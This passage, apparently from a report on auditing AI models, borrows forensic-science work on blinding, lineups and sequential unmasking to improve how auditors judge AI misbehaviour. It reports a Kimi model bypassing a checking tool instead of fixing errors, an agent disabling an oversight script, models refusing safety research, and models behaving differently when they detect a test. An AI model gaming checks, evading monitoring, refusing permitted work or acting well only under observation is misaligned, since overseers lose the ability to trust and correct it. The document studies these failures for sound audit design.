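| Same recipe, with the order of subtraction in each pair decided by chance | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The real direction beat the first two kinds but not the third, where the p-value of 5/321 (1.6%) was above the 1% threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. The four fillers that did better were near-copies of the real direction, with similarities to it between 0.80 and 0.93.

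Near-copies arise because of how the recipe works. When chance decides the order of subtraction, most of the differences cancel out and leave a short average. Scaling this up to full strength also scales up whatever remains of the original direction. Luo and colleagues show that the typical similarity, in either direction, is roughly

A = (typical size of a pair's difference along the real direction) / (typical size of the whole difference).

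Here A was 0.61, and the measured value was 0.58. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more pairs doesn't help.

A direction can pass this comparison. One that makes a model continue English text in French outperformed a similar set of fillers in two models. Luo and colleagues keep the original verdict but recommend publishing how closely the fillers resemble the tested direction, which takes one line of algebra and no further runs of the model. For the sycophancy direction, an auditor could then report that it had more effect than random directions, but that the test couldn't distinguish it from scrambled versions of itself, a quarter of which closely resembled it.

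## Blinding the people and models that judge the evidence

Fillers and random controls can expose a careless judge, but a judge who knows which candidate the auditor suspects can avoid choosing a filler without reading the evidence. Blinding means keeping that knowledge from anyone whose judgement it could sway. Crime laboratories and police forces do this in several ways, most of which would work in an audit with modest effort. The model under test is the hardest participant to blind, because it may detect that it is being tested.

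### How background stories sway experts

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. A colleague showed each expert a pair of prints that the expert had matched in a real case about five years earlier, but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid bombing. The colleague also told the experts to ignore this and look only at the prints. The experts had agreed to be tested at some point that year, but didn't know that this was the test.

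Three of the five experts now called the prints a definite non-match, one found too little information to decide, and one stood by the match. Two others, who hadn't heard the story, confirmed all five matches.

Five people is a very small sample, and none of them re-examined old prints without the story, so ordinary inconsistency may explain some of the changes, though probably not all. If examiners change their conclusions 10% of the time, four or more out of five would do so in about one experiment in 2,200. Even if the rate were 30% for difficult prints, the chance would be only 3%. But the story was unusually strong, because anyone who believed it had an excellent reason to think that the prints didn't match.

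Dror and Charlton (2006) followed this with milder stories. Six experts each re-examined eight pairs of prints, four they had once matched and four they had once excluded. Half the pairs came with no story, as a control. The others came with a story that contradicted the earlier decision, for example that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime.

| Earlier decision | Changed without a story | Changed with a contradicting story |
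|---|---|---|
| Match | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Exclusion | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

On its own, this experiment is weak evidence of bias. Four of the six experts changed at least one decision, but one of them did so only on a pair that came without a story. If the stories had no effect, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least four of the six changes fell on pairs with stories. No story suggesting guilt turned an exclusion into a match, which is the kind of error that leads to wrongful convictions.

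Expectations seem to sway judges more when the evidence is ambiguous. In an earlier experiment by Dror's group, 27 students judged 47% of ambiguous fingerprint pairs to be matches without a story, and 58% after reading about violent crimes and seeing upsetting photographs. Clear pairs showed no such rise. All the students saw the pairs without stories first, so practice or tiredness may have contributed. If the pattern holds for audits, a judge's expectations will matter most when the evidence is a rambling chain of thought and least when it is a count of disabled scripts.

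Cooper and Meterko (2019), in *Cognitive bias research in forensic science*, reviewed 29 studies from 14 forensic disciplines and set aside two as too flawed to be useful. Among studies of working analysts and trainees, nine pointed to an effect from information about the suspect or the crime, four from knowing an earlier examiner's conclusion, and four from how the analyst received the comparison samples. The reviewers work for the Innocence Project, which tries to free wrongly convicted people, so they may have expected to find bias. A count of studies doesn't show how large the effects are. Still, the review makes it hard to dismiss the early fingerprint results as flukes.

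Auditors of AI systems mostly read logs and files, so digital forensic examiners, who search computers for evidence, may be the closest comparison. Sunde and Dror (2021) gave 53 examiners from eight countries the same evidence file with different background information. According to The Justice Gap, a magazine about law, examiners whose background information suggested innocence recorded the fewest observations, and those whose information hinted at guilt recorded the most. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* adds that examiners agreed poorly with each other, which makes differences between such small groups less certain. If the effect is real, a blind reviewer who reads only an examiner's notes can't fully correct for it, because the notes leave out observations that the examiner didn't record.

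Biasing information can change experts' conclusions without pushing them towards the answer it suggests. In an experiment published in 2009, fingerprint specialists and novices checked comparisons after hearing what an earlier examiner had supposedly concluded. The novices tended to follow the suggestion, even when it was wrong. The specialists became more cautious, giving fewer definite answers and fewer wrong ones than specialists who had heard nothing. They may have guessed what the researchers were testing. Such caution is harmful if it makes an examiner miss a true match.

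Experts are poor judges of their own bias. Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2017) surveyed 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries. While 71% agreed that bias was a concern in forensic science, only 26% thought it affected their own judgements. Many believed they could overcome it by trying, and fewer than half supported blind testing. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* argues that trying doesn't work because cognitive bias is subconscious. Being told to ignore the Madrid story did not protect four of the five experts. An auditor's promise to keep an open mind therefore can't replace withholding the information.

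### Double-blind lineups

Without double-blind testing, the officer who shows the photographs can unintentionally reveal which one is the suspect, by leaning forward when the witness reaches it or by asking the witness to look again when they hesitate over a filler.

Greathouse and Kovera (2009) had 234 people act as administrators and witnesses in photo lineups. Administrators who knew which photograph showed the suspect influenced witnesses most when the witnesses saw all the photographs together and heard biased instructions, both of which encourage guessing. Under those conditions, witnesses picked the suspect more often and fillers less often than they did with blind administrators. This suggests that the administrators were mainly steering witnesses who would otherwise have picked a filler, rather than those who would have picked nobody. Across the experiment, an identification of the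 suspect was twice as diagnostic of guilt when the administrator was blind.

To see how steering can do this, suppose that in each kind of lineup, the administrator gets 40% of the witnesses who would have picked a filler to pick the suspect instead.

| Choice, out of 100 witnesses | Guilty suspect, blind | Guilty suspect, steered | Innocent suspect, blind | Innocent suspect, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
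| Suspect | 50 | 58 | 10 | 30 |
| A filler | 20 | 12 | 50 | 30 |
| Nobody | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 |

Steering adds eight correct identifications and twenty false ones, so the likelihood ratio for an identification falls from 50/10 = 5 to 58/30, or about 1.9. Steering also reduces the number of filler choices, which makes the lineup look more reliable even though it is less so. An audit has the same problem if the judges know the favoured explanation, so a low rate of filler choices would not show that their judgments are reliable.

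Clark and colleagues argued in 2013 that steering witnesses toward the suspect can make identifications more accurate if most suspects are guilty. Amendola, Valdovinos Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide Survey of Policies and Practices in Eyewitness Identification*, acknowledge this but reply that a steered witness no longer provides independent evidence. A jury that hears both the detective's case and the identification would hear the detective's opinion twice.

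Amendola and colleagues compared five sets of American lineup guidelines. The oldest, from 1999, called for more research on blinding, and the other four recommend it. Practice has been slower to change. Amendola and colleagues also surveyed police agencies, mostly about 2019, and 187 (22.3%) responded. Of the 107 agencies that answered a question about who knew which photograph showed the suspect, 55% said the case detective, 27% the lineup administrator and 5% the prosecutor. Only 13% said that none of these people knew, which the researchers interpret as probable double-blind testing.

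The true share may be higher, because a lineup is still blind if the detective knows who the suspect is but the officer showing the photographs doesn't. The percentages add up to 100, so each agency seems to have chosen one answer, and we can't tell from those answers how often the detective also showed the photographs.

Some agencies had trouble finding an officer who knew nothing about the case, which is unsurprising when 57% of those that responded had fewer than 25 officers. A cheaper method, the folder shuffle, lets even the case detective run the lineup:

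1. The detective puts each photograph in its own folder.
2. The detective shuffles the folders, so that nobody knows which photograph is where.
3. The witness opens one folder at a time, where the detective can't see the contents, and decides on each photograph before moving on.

Among agencies that showed paper photographs one at a time, 62% recommended this. The survey's open comments also showed that some officers confused blinding with showing photographs one at a time, which is a separate procedure. An officer who knows the order can steer a witness as easily when the photographs are shown one at a time as when they are shown together. Similarly, shuffling a list of explanations does not blind the judge if the auditor then discusses the list with the judge.

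### Case managers and blind re-examination

A crime laboratory can't keep everybody ignorant of a case, because somebody has to decide what to test. Some laboratories therefore divide the work between a case manager, who knows the context, and examiners who don't. A typical arrangement has five steps:

1. The case manager reads the file, talks to the detectives and decides which items to examine.
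2. The manager gives an examiner those items, along with any facts that the examination requires, and withholds the rest.
3. The examiner records a conclusion and the reasons for it.
4. The manager gives the same items to a second examiner, who doesn't know what the first one concluded, or who the first one was.
5. The manager compares the two records and keeps both on file, even if they disagree.

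The second examination is blind only if the request for it reveals nothing about the first examiner's conclusion. If a laboratory re-examines matches but not exclusions, every second examiner knows that a colleague has already declared a match. The manager can prevent this by also sending some exclusions and inconclusive cases for re-examination, although this adds work on cases that nobody doubts.

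Blind re-examination doesn't detect errors that both examiners share. Two people who learned the same faulty method will often agree, and so will two AI judges from the same developer. It also doesn't protect against the manager's expectations. A manager who is convinced of a suspect's guilt may send only that suspect's prints to the laboratory, and two blind examiners wouldn't learn that there were other possible suspects. The lead investigator of an audit could similarly leave plausible explanations off the list to be tested, so someone else should check the list before testing begins.

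Computer rankings can undo the blinding too. Fingerprint examiners who search a database get a list of candidates ranked by similarity, and researchers have found that examiners make more false matches near the top of the list than near the bottom. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports bias in a similar task with faces. An auditor who asks someone to judge whether training examples resemble a harmful behaviour should therefore hide the influence scores, shuffle the examples and mix in some with low scores.

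### What an examiner needs to know

Examiners sometimes object that they can't interpret evidence without its context, and they are partly right. A fingerprint examiner may need to know that a print came from a curved bottle, because the surface can distort it, but not that the bottle's owner has confessed. In 2015, the US National Commission on Forensic Science defined information as relevant to a task if a competent analyst needs it to draw a conclusion from the designated evidence by an accepted method.

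A more serious objection is that a confession is evidence of guilt and makes a match more likely, so an examiner who wants to know the truth should take it into account. But the court already has the confession and will combine it with whatever the examiner reports.

Suppose a suspect's starting odds of guilt are 1 to 100, and a confession and a fingerprint each have a likelihood ratio of 10. Together they multiply the odds by 100, which makes guilt and innocence equally probable. If the examiner lets the confession raise the fingerprint's apparent ratio to 100 without telling the court, the court will multiply the odds by 1,000. The probability of guilt will then appear to be 91% instead of 50%, with no new evidence.

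An audit team can count the same evidence twice when a judge knows earlier results. Suppose a judge hears that last month's evaluation found deception, and partly for that reason calls an ambiguous passage in a chain of thought deceptive. A report that cites the passage and the evaluation as two separate findings would then overstate the evidence.

A judge assessing why the coding agent disabled a script needs the agent's instructions, the tools it had and a description of what each command does. The judge doesn't need the favoured explanation, the developer's name, the agent's earlier record or the planned release date. Some necessary information can also bias the judge. If the script was called "oversight monitor", the judge can't assess the agent's motive without knowing that it saw this name, but the name also suggests a motive. Laboratories handle such cases with sequential unmasking,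 which controls when an examiner sees each item.

### Three roles in an audit

The same division of labour works in an audit with three parties. One chooses the candidate explanations, another runs the tests, and a third judges the results without seeing their labels.

| Role | Task | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | List the explanations and fillers, write down what each predicts, design the tests and keep the key to the labels | Nothing |
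| Tester | Run every test the same number of times, and deal with crashes and unusable output | Which explanation the investigator favours |
| Judge | Read the results under neutral labels, then record a choice and a level of confidence | The favoured explanation, the key and other judges' answers |

Blinding the tester is useful even when a script runs the tests, because people still decide when to restart a crashed run, which outputs are too garbled to count, and whether a surprising result comes from a bug. A tester who expects the suspected component to matter will probably look harder for bugs when the results suggest it doesn't. If blinding the tester is impractical, the investigator should at least write the rules for restarts and exclusions beforehand and apply them to every condition.

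The judge's copy of the results needs to hide which condition each result came from. For a component, the auditor can label the suspected set and the random sets "set A" to "set K", put them in random order, and remove file names and dates. Transcripts are harder to blind because the text may reveal the condition. If the agent disabled a monitoring script in one version and a harmless slow script in the other, a reader can tell the versions apart immediately.

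One solution is to split the judgement between two judges. The first reads copies of the transcripts in which both scripts are called "script X", and answers narrow questions, such as whether the agent disabled the script, what reason it gave and whether it mentioned what it had done. This keeps theories about monitoring from influencing those answers. The second judge sees the real names and interprets the motive. The names should be replaced after the run, since renaming the script beforehand would change what the agent saw.

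The investigator can check the blinding by asking judges to guess the condition of each transcript. If two conditions are equally common, random guessing on 60 transcripts should produce about 30 correct answers, and would produce 38 or more only about 3% of the time. A high score may mean that a label leaked, or that the judge recognised the condition because the agent behaved very differently in it, just as patients in a drug trial may guess that they got the real drug because they feel better. Asking judges why they guessed as they did usually helps to distinguish these explanations.

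A small team may not have enough people for three separate parties. One person can still get some of the benefit by having a script replace the condition names with random codes, then finishing the analysis, including all exclusions, before opening the key. Some physicists use a similar method, called blind analysis, to stop themselves from looking for errors only when a result disagrees with expectations. The investigator will still know the favoured explanation, so a colleague from another project should read any transcripts that call for interpretation. In auditing games, whole teams have worked without knowing what they were looking for.

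### Blinding an AI judge

Auditors increasingly use language models to judge transcripts because there are too many for people to read. A model is easier to blind than a person in one way. If each case starts a new conversation, nothing carries over from earlier cases, and the prompt is a complete record of what the auditor told the model about the case.

According to Gupta and colleagues, many studies of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broad misbehaviour, use leading phrases such as "I am worried it might be harmful" in the judge's prompt. In the prompt that Gupta and colleagues reproduce, the researchers also end by stressing that they don't want to miss any harmful cases. A laboratory manager who introduced a fingerprint with those words would be giving the examiner contextual information. The companion prompt for rating whether an answer is coherent contains no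 such hint.

Gupta and colleagues didn't test the prompt with and without the phrase, so their work doesn't show how much the phrase matters. They did test other choices by scoring the same answers in several ways. The answers came from the Llama model they had trained on unpopular tastes in art and music. The judge scored each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and low scores counted as misaligned.

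| Judge model | Misaligned if the score is below 30 | Misaligned if the score is 30 or below |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.0% | 12.9% |

The misalignment rate rose from 3.7% to 12.9% for the same set of answers. Counting a score of exactly 30 as misaligned affected the rate more than changing the judge did. Judges often give round scores, so many answers score exactly 30. For a model trained on bad legal advice, counting those answers as misaligned raised the rate from 26.9% to 42.0%.

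The remedy is to stop relying on the single number that the judge writes. Gupta and colleagues averaged the possible scores from GPT-4o mini, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. These averages seldom land exactly on 30, and the rate for the art and music model was 5.9% under either rule. They couldn't do this with GPT-5 mini because OpenAI doesn't release its probabilities. An auditor without these probabilities can avoid a round threshold or report the rate under both rules.

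A leading phrase in the judge's prompt can bias the comparison even if the auditor uses the same prompt for the suspected model and a control. It would do no harm if it raised both models' measured rates of harmful answers equally. But if it mainly affects judgments of ambiguous answers, as the stories did with the students' fingerprints, it will raise the rate more for whichever model gives more of them. Suppose 2% of each model's answers are clearly harmful, while 5% of the control's and 25% of the suspected model's are ambiguous but harmless. If the phrase leads the judge to label 40% of the ambiguous answers harmful, the control scores 4% and the suspected model 12%. The auditor would report a threefold difference, although the two models gave harmful answers equally often.

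Auditors can measure the effect of a leading phrase by scoring only a few hundred answers with that phrase, with a neutral prompt and with an opposite phrase, such as one that expresses confidence in the model. If the gap between the models' scores changes with the wording, the result depends partly on the wording. The neutral prompt should be the main one either way. Gupta and colleagues also cite research in which judges reacted differently to positive and negative versions of logically equivalent prompts, so it is worth asking both "is this answer harmful?" and "is this answer harmless?"

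A judge can also go wrong by knowing facts that the tested model didn't have. DeceptionBench is a set of 150 scenarios designed to elicit deception from a model. In one, a wealthy client asks the model to show the tax authority a certificate for a $50,000 donation that never happened. The prompt doesn't mention that the donation is fake, but the judge is told, and it condemns a model that presents the certificate. Gupta and colleagues found that 27 of the scenarios, or 18%, had at least one version in which the tested model lacked a fact that the judge had. In such cases, the judge may correctly identify a false statement but wrongly call it deceptive. A judge assessing motive should see the information the model was given, with any later discoveries clearly marked as unavailable to the model.

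High agreement with human raters doesn't rule out such problems. DeceptionBench reported 97.1% agreement, but people who read the same note as the judge would probably make the same mistake. An agreement figure tests the blinding only if the human raters work from neutral instructions and don't see the judge's scores.

A judge can sometimes work out what the auditor has withheld. A model's style may reveal which company made it, and a judge from the same company might treat it differently. Removing names from transcripts helps. Paraphrasing the transcripts would remove more clues, but it could also remove the hesitation or evasiveness that the judge should be assessing. Using judges from several developers avoids this trade-off, and disagreement that matches the judges' companies would be a warning sign of bias.

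### Independent auditors who are not blind

Developers often answer doubts about an audit by citing the auditor's independence, which reduces the auditor's interest in a particular answer but doesn't prevent the auditor from knowing what others expect. The examiner for Mayfield's defence was independent of the FBI and still confirmed its mistake.

Knowing who is paying can bias an evaluator's judgment. Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' risk, and led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. Outside auditors could be biased in a similar way, because they always know which developer granted them access and usually hope to get it again.

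An embedded evaluator, who works in the developer's offices, may get better access but is even harder to blind. The evaluator will hear the staff's theories about the model and may come to share them. A contractual right to publish would make it harder for the company to suppress an unwelcome finding, but it wouldn't keep the evaluator from hearing those theories.

Embedded evaluators are well placed to act as case managers. They could use their access to choose tests and collect transcripts, then send unlabelled copies to colleagues who have never visited the company. Those colleagues would need permission to read the transcripts, which may be confidential, so an access agreement should grant it from the start.

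### Models that know they are in a test

Drug trials blind patients as well as doctors, because patients who know what they are taking may behave or feel differently. An audited model is in the patient's position. If it detects that it is being tested, its good behaviour may show only how it acts in situations it recognises as tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to make tests less recognisable to the models being tested. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes an evaluation of three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5. The researchers simulated a coding agent at work inside an AI company and gave the models chances to sabotage safety research. Models considered that they might be in a test much less often in this simulation than in Petri, on which the researchers based it.

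AISI then checked whether models recognised tests by their simulated surroundings or by the task. Its researchers summarised tasks from their own everyday use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran them through the simulation. Models couldn't reliably tell these runs from the real sessions, but they could still tell the alignment tests from ordinary use. The simulated surroundings were convincing, but the chance to sabotage safety research made the tests suspicious.

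None of the three models sabotaged anything, though Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to do the research. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not have been thinking about that during the test, so the result still has some value. AISI warns, however, that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

Some models raise the possibility that they are being tested without being asked, as Gemini did in the shutdown experiments. A model may consider this possibility without believing it, and may behave the same whether or not it believes it. But an auditor can't assume that the model is blind to the test.

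Clean runs can be much weaker evidence of honesty if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model sabotages half of its tasks when it suspects nothing and none when it suspects a test. If it never suspected a test, ten clean runs would be strong evidence against sabotage, because the model would produce them only about 1 time in 1,000. If it suspects a test 95% of the time, it sabotages only 2.5% of runs and has an 8% chance of producing a hundred clean ones. A hundred clean runs are then only about 13 times as likely from an honest model as from this one. Even that ratio is optimistic, because the 5% of runs in which the model suspects nothing may be those with the least to sabotage.

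A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make bad behaviour harder to interpret, since a model that treats a shutdown warning as part of a puzzle may not be resisting shutdown. An auditor should record how often the model mentions being tested in each condition and compare its behaviour with and without such mentions. This comparison is imperfect because a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and whatever prompted the suspicion may also have affected the behaviour. Replaying real tasks, as AISI did, gives a better baseline for ordinary work, but it can't supply a realistic opportunity for serious sabotage because real users seldom offer one.

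## Deciding the order in which evidence and explanations are seen

An auditor can blind a judge to facts that the judgement doesn't need, such as the planned release date. But some facts that the judge does need can also bias them. For example, anyone judging a model's motive has to read its chain of thought, which may then influence how they interpret everything else. The auditor can still decide when the judge reads it.

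Sequential presentation and sequential unmasking are separate procedures, and a police force could adopt either without the other. In sequential presentation, a witness sees one candidate's photograph at a time and decides on each before seeing the next. In sequential unmasking, an examiner receives the evidence in a fixed order and records a judgement at each stage.

### One face at a time

In 1984, Wells proposed that a witness who sees all the photographs together tends to choose the person who looks most like the culprit. Someone will look most like the culprit even if everyone in the lineup is innocent. A witness who sees the photographs one at a time and has to answer yes or no to each, without knowing how many are left, can't easily compare the faces and should rely more on memory.

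Lindsay and Wells tested this idea in 1985 with a staged theft. When witnesses saw the photographs together, 58% identified the thief if he was in the lineup, and 43% picked the innocent suspect if the thief wasn't. When they saw the photographs one at a time, the figures were 50% and 17%. The likelihood ratio for an identification rose from 1.3 to 2.9.

Steblay, Dysart and Wells (2011) combined 72 comparisons of simultaneous and sequential lineups, with 13,143 participants. In the 27 comparisons that tested both formats with and without the culprit, the sequential format reduced correct identifications by 8 percentage points and mistaken choices from lineups without the culprit by 22 points. By 2013, about 30% of the American police agencies that used photo lineups had adopted the sequential format.

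Mickes, Flowe and Wixted (2012), in *Receiver operating characteristic analysis of eyewitness memory*, objected to using the likelihood ratio to compare lineups. The ratio rises whenever witnesses become more reluctant to choose, even if they are no better at telling the guilty from the innocent. Suppose that a guilty suspect matches a witness's memory 1.5 standard deviations better than an innocent one, on average. A witness who picks anyone more than one standard deviation above the innocent average will pick 69% of guilty suspects and 16% of innocent ones, a ratio of 4.4. If the same witness, with the same memory, raises that threshold to 1.5 standard deviations, the figures fall to 50% and 7%, and the ratio rises to 7.5.

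A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve separates caution from accuracy by plotting correct identifications against false ones at every level of caution, from witnesses' most confident choices to their least confident. A procedure whose curve lies above another's produces more correct identifications for the same rate of false ones. Mickes and colleagues drew such curves in three experiments, and the sequential format appeared to be worse.

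Caution alone doesn't seem to explain the 1985 result. Under the same simple model, witnesses who saw all the photographs at once and were cautious enough to pick only 17% of innocent suspects would have identified 28% of thieves, not the 50% observed. But this was a single experiment, and later ones suggested the opposite.

In 2015, Wells, Steblay and Dysart published a field experiment with 494 witnesses to real crimes. Under double-blind conditions, a laptop showed each witness either a simultaneous or a sequential lineup, chosen at random. Witnesses picked the suspect about 25% of the time, with no significant difference between formats, but they picked fillers 18% of the time from simultaneous lineups and 11% from sequential ones. The lower filler rate suggests an advantage for the sequential format, since picking a filler is always an error, but with roughly 250 witnesses in each group,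 the experiment could easily have missed a five-point drop in suspect identifications, and nobody knew which suspects were guilty.

Official guidance no longer favours the sequential format. A National Academy of Sciences committee concluded in 2014 that ROC analysis was a better way to compare lineups than the ratio, and endorsed neither format. None of the nine recommendations that Wells, Kovera and colleagues made in 2020 requires either format.

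### Showing a list of explanations to a judge

A judge model's choice can depend on where each explanation appears in the list. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) found that, in models that handle both text and images, reordering the answer options changed the answers 36% of the time on average. Reordering pieces of evidence changed them 41% of the time. Some of these changes are random. On one set of questions with several images, one model gave different answers in 3% of cases when the order stayed the same and 10% when it changed. For another model, the figures were 10% and 14%.

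The simplest remedy for order effects is to rotate the list of explanations. With five explanations, five orders are enough for each to appear once in every position, and the auditor can then check whether the judge favours a position. Rerunning one order several times shows how much of the variation is random.

The auditor could also show each explanation in a new conversation. The judge would then have no memory of the other explanations, which makes the presentation more strictly sequential than it can be for a human witness. But the lineup research suggests that the judge may just become more cautious, so fewer accusations wouldn't show that its judgement had improved.

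Another drawback of judging explanations separately is that an auditor has to compare them to know which one makes the evidence more probable, whereas a witness compares each face with a memory. A sensible compromise is for the judge to first rate how well each explanation, taken alone, predicts each result, and then see the whole list with those ratings and choose. The auditor keeps a record of both the ratings and the choice.

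### How the Mayfield fingerprint changed

The FBI's wrong identification of Brandon Mayfield after the Madrid bombings shows how the order of evidence can alter what an expert sees. A search of the bureau's fingerprint database had returned Mayfield's print as a possible match for the blurred print on the bag of detonators. According to the official review of the case, quoted on the website Forensic Resources, a search of so large a database can find a confusingly similar print, which makes careful comparison especially important.

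The FBI examiners reasoned backwards, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). After finding ten points of unusual similarity, they looked for further features in Mayfield's clear fingerprint and searched for them in the blurred one. Murky details began to look like matching features, and the count eventually reached as many as 17. The examiners also overlooked "important differences" between the prints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI’s Sloppy Work* (2006). Mayfield was arrested on 6 May 2004 and held in secret for two weeks as a material witness (Ryan, *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest*, 2006).

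The seven extra points may have been much weaker evidence than they looked. An examiner who searches a murky area for a particular detail may find it almost as often when the print is someone else's, in which case the seven points together multiply the odds of a match by little more than 1. If they had been independent observations, each twice as probable if the prints came from the same finger as if they didn't, they would have multiplied the odds by 2⁷, or 128.

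To help prevent this circular reasoning, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General recommended that examiners document the features of a crime-scene print before comparing it with anyone's prints. It also recommended changes to blind verification. Documenting the features first would have exposed the seven late additions, though perhaps not the ten similarities that the database search had helped produce.

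### Sequential unmasking

Dror and colleagues set out a stricter version of this rule in 2015, called linear sequential unmasking. For a fingerprint, it works roughly as follows:

1. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone, marks its features and records how confident they are in each.
2. The examiner then receives the suspect's print and compares the two.
3. The examiner may revise the original marks only within limits, for example where confidence was low, and has to log each change.

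The limits matter because a log doesn't prevent a biased change. It only makes the change visible to someone who reads the log.

The original procedure covered comparisons between a trace and a known sample. In 2021, Dror and Kukucka proposed an expanded version for all expert judgements, including those where there is no suspect's sample to hold back. CSAFE (2025), an American research centre for forensic statistics, lists the expanded version's three criteria for ordering information. Biasing power is how strongly an item might incline an analyst towards a particular conclusion. Objectivity is how much different analysts would agree on what the item means, and relevance is how much it matters to the task. The analyst should start with items that are relevant and objective and have little biasing power.

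The table applies these criteria to a judge assessing why a coding agent disabled a script. The ratings are rough and would vary by case.

| Item | Biasing power | Objectivity | Relevance | When the judge sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions and tools | Low | High | High | First |
| Log of the agent's actions | Low | High | High | First |
| How often the agent does this in altered environments | Moderate | High | High | Second |
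| Chain of thought | High | Low | High | Third |
| Reports of the model's earlier misbehaviour | High | Moderate | Low | Never, or after the final judgement |

The judge writes down a probability for each explanation at every stage. If the probability of sabotage rises from 30% to 85% when the judge reads the chain of thought, readers of the audit report can see how much the finding depends on that one item.

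Direct tests of the whole procedure appear to be scarce. *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* describes the expanded version as based on empirically verified principles. Experiments show that irrelevant facts can sway experts, but they don't show that laboratories using this procedure make fewer mistakes. The same paper observes that, intuitively, the best protection against biasing information is not to have it. Sequencing is therefore best kept for information the judge needs.

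Language models are also sensitive to the order of evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among neutral items. In four models, the evidence moved the stated probability further when it came first, although its position should have made no difference. An AI judge that reads the chain of thought first may therefore give it too much weight in the verdict.

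*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) found that reordering the evidence in medical cases changed 29.0% to 52.9% of final outcomes, depending on the model. In some runs, the model made its diagnosis before seeing all the reordered evidence. When a model saw all of it in both orders, the outcomes differed in only 6.2% to 20.6% of comparisons, excluding one model that rarely saw it all. Stopping early may therefore explain much of the effect, so an auditor should require an AI judge to read everything before giving a final answer. The auditor can keep the order of the stages fixed but shuffle the items within each stage from run to run.

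### The model forensics protocol

*Model Incrimination* sets out the most developed procedure for investigating a model's motives. The investigator first reads chains of thought to find possible explanations, then tests them by changing the prompt or environment. Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz, who ran the funding-email study, wrote the paper with Rajamanoharan and Nanda, and they call the wider field model forensics.

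*If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes counterfactuals from predictions. A counterfactual removes or alters one factor to measure its effect on the behaviour. A prediction is something that should be true if an explanation is right, and testing it may involve a new situation. Investigations often begin with counterfactuals and move to predictions as explanations become more specific.

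The case of Kimi K2 Thinking shows how to combine these steps. In 13% of runs, Kimi broke its instructions and bypassed a checking tool instead of fixing the errors in a software library. In its chains of thought, it often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. It also rationalised its approach, for example by claiming that it was more proper than the user's. These remarks suggested laziness, but they could also have come from a model that sincerely believed the errors were not its responsibility. The investigators tested predictions from three explanations.

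| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi was avoiding work | With fewer errors to fix, it bypasses the check less often | It did |
| Kimi thought it shouldn't fix the errors | When asked about the situation in the third person, it sometimes advises leaving them | It never did |
| Kimi knew the developer would disapprove | After a workaround, it more often chooses a narrow review that would miss what it had done | It didn't |

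The case for laziness depends on both results, because the first could also occur if the model considered the errors out of scope. An honest engineer might fix three old errors in passing but treat 500 as a separate project, so this explanation also predicts fewer workarounds when there are fewer errors. The third-person question helps to separate the two explanations, because a model that considered the errors out of scope should sometimes have said so.

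The last test bears on whether Kimi knew it was acting against the developer's wishes. Kimi did not choose the narrow review, but this is weak evidence of innocence, because Kimi might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice of reviews, or known that it was breaking the rules but been unwilling to cover it up. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* concludes that Kimi was lazy and that there is no substantial evidence of misalignment, but concedes that this conclusion could easily be wrong.

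The post also advises investigators to change their minds very little when a prediction fails, unless they have good reason to think the test would have worked if the explanation were true. This is sensible when testing whether a model is dangerous, since a badly designed test could miss the danger. But applying the rule to a favoured explanation would produce confirmation bias, because the investigator would accept successes and excuse failures.

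A positive control can prevent this. Before offering Kimi the choice of reviews, the auditor could instruct a copy to hide its workarounds and see whether the copy chooses the narrow review. If it does, the test can detect at least deliberate hiding, and a negative result from the ordinary model is stronger evidence that it isn't hiding its workarounds. If the copy doesn't choose the narrow review, the auditor should redesign the test before learning how the ordinary model behaves.

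### When to read the chain of thought

Sequential unmasking would hold back the chain of thought because it is suggestive and open to interpretation, but the model forensics protocol has investigators read it first because they need ideas. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that even a perfect tool for answering yes-or-no questions about a model couldn't replace the chain of thought, because an investigator has to know which questions to ask.

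Reading a model's chain of thought may help an outsider predict what the model will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict, from a transcript alone, which edits would change the behaviour of Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. Opus ranked an edit that changed the behaviour above one that didn't 81% of the time when Qwen answered directly, and 87% when the transcript included Qwen's reasoning. The two figures come from different sets of behaviours, so the reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

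The chain of thought can also contain a confident but wrong explanation. Given a list of 14 television shows and asked to write a story about two of them, Qwen picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs. The reason given in its chain of thought was that the show had been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when Karvonen and colleagues moved it to the end, Qwen picked it in only four of 30 runs. An auditor who read the reasoning first might have tested shows of varying fame without changing their order.

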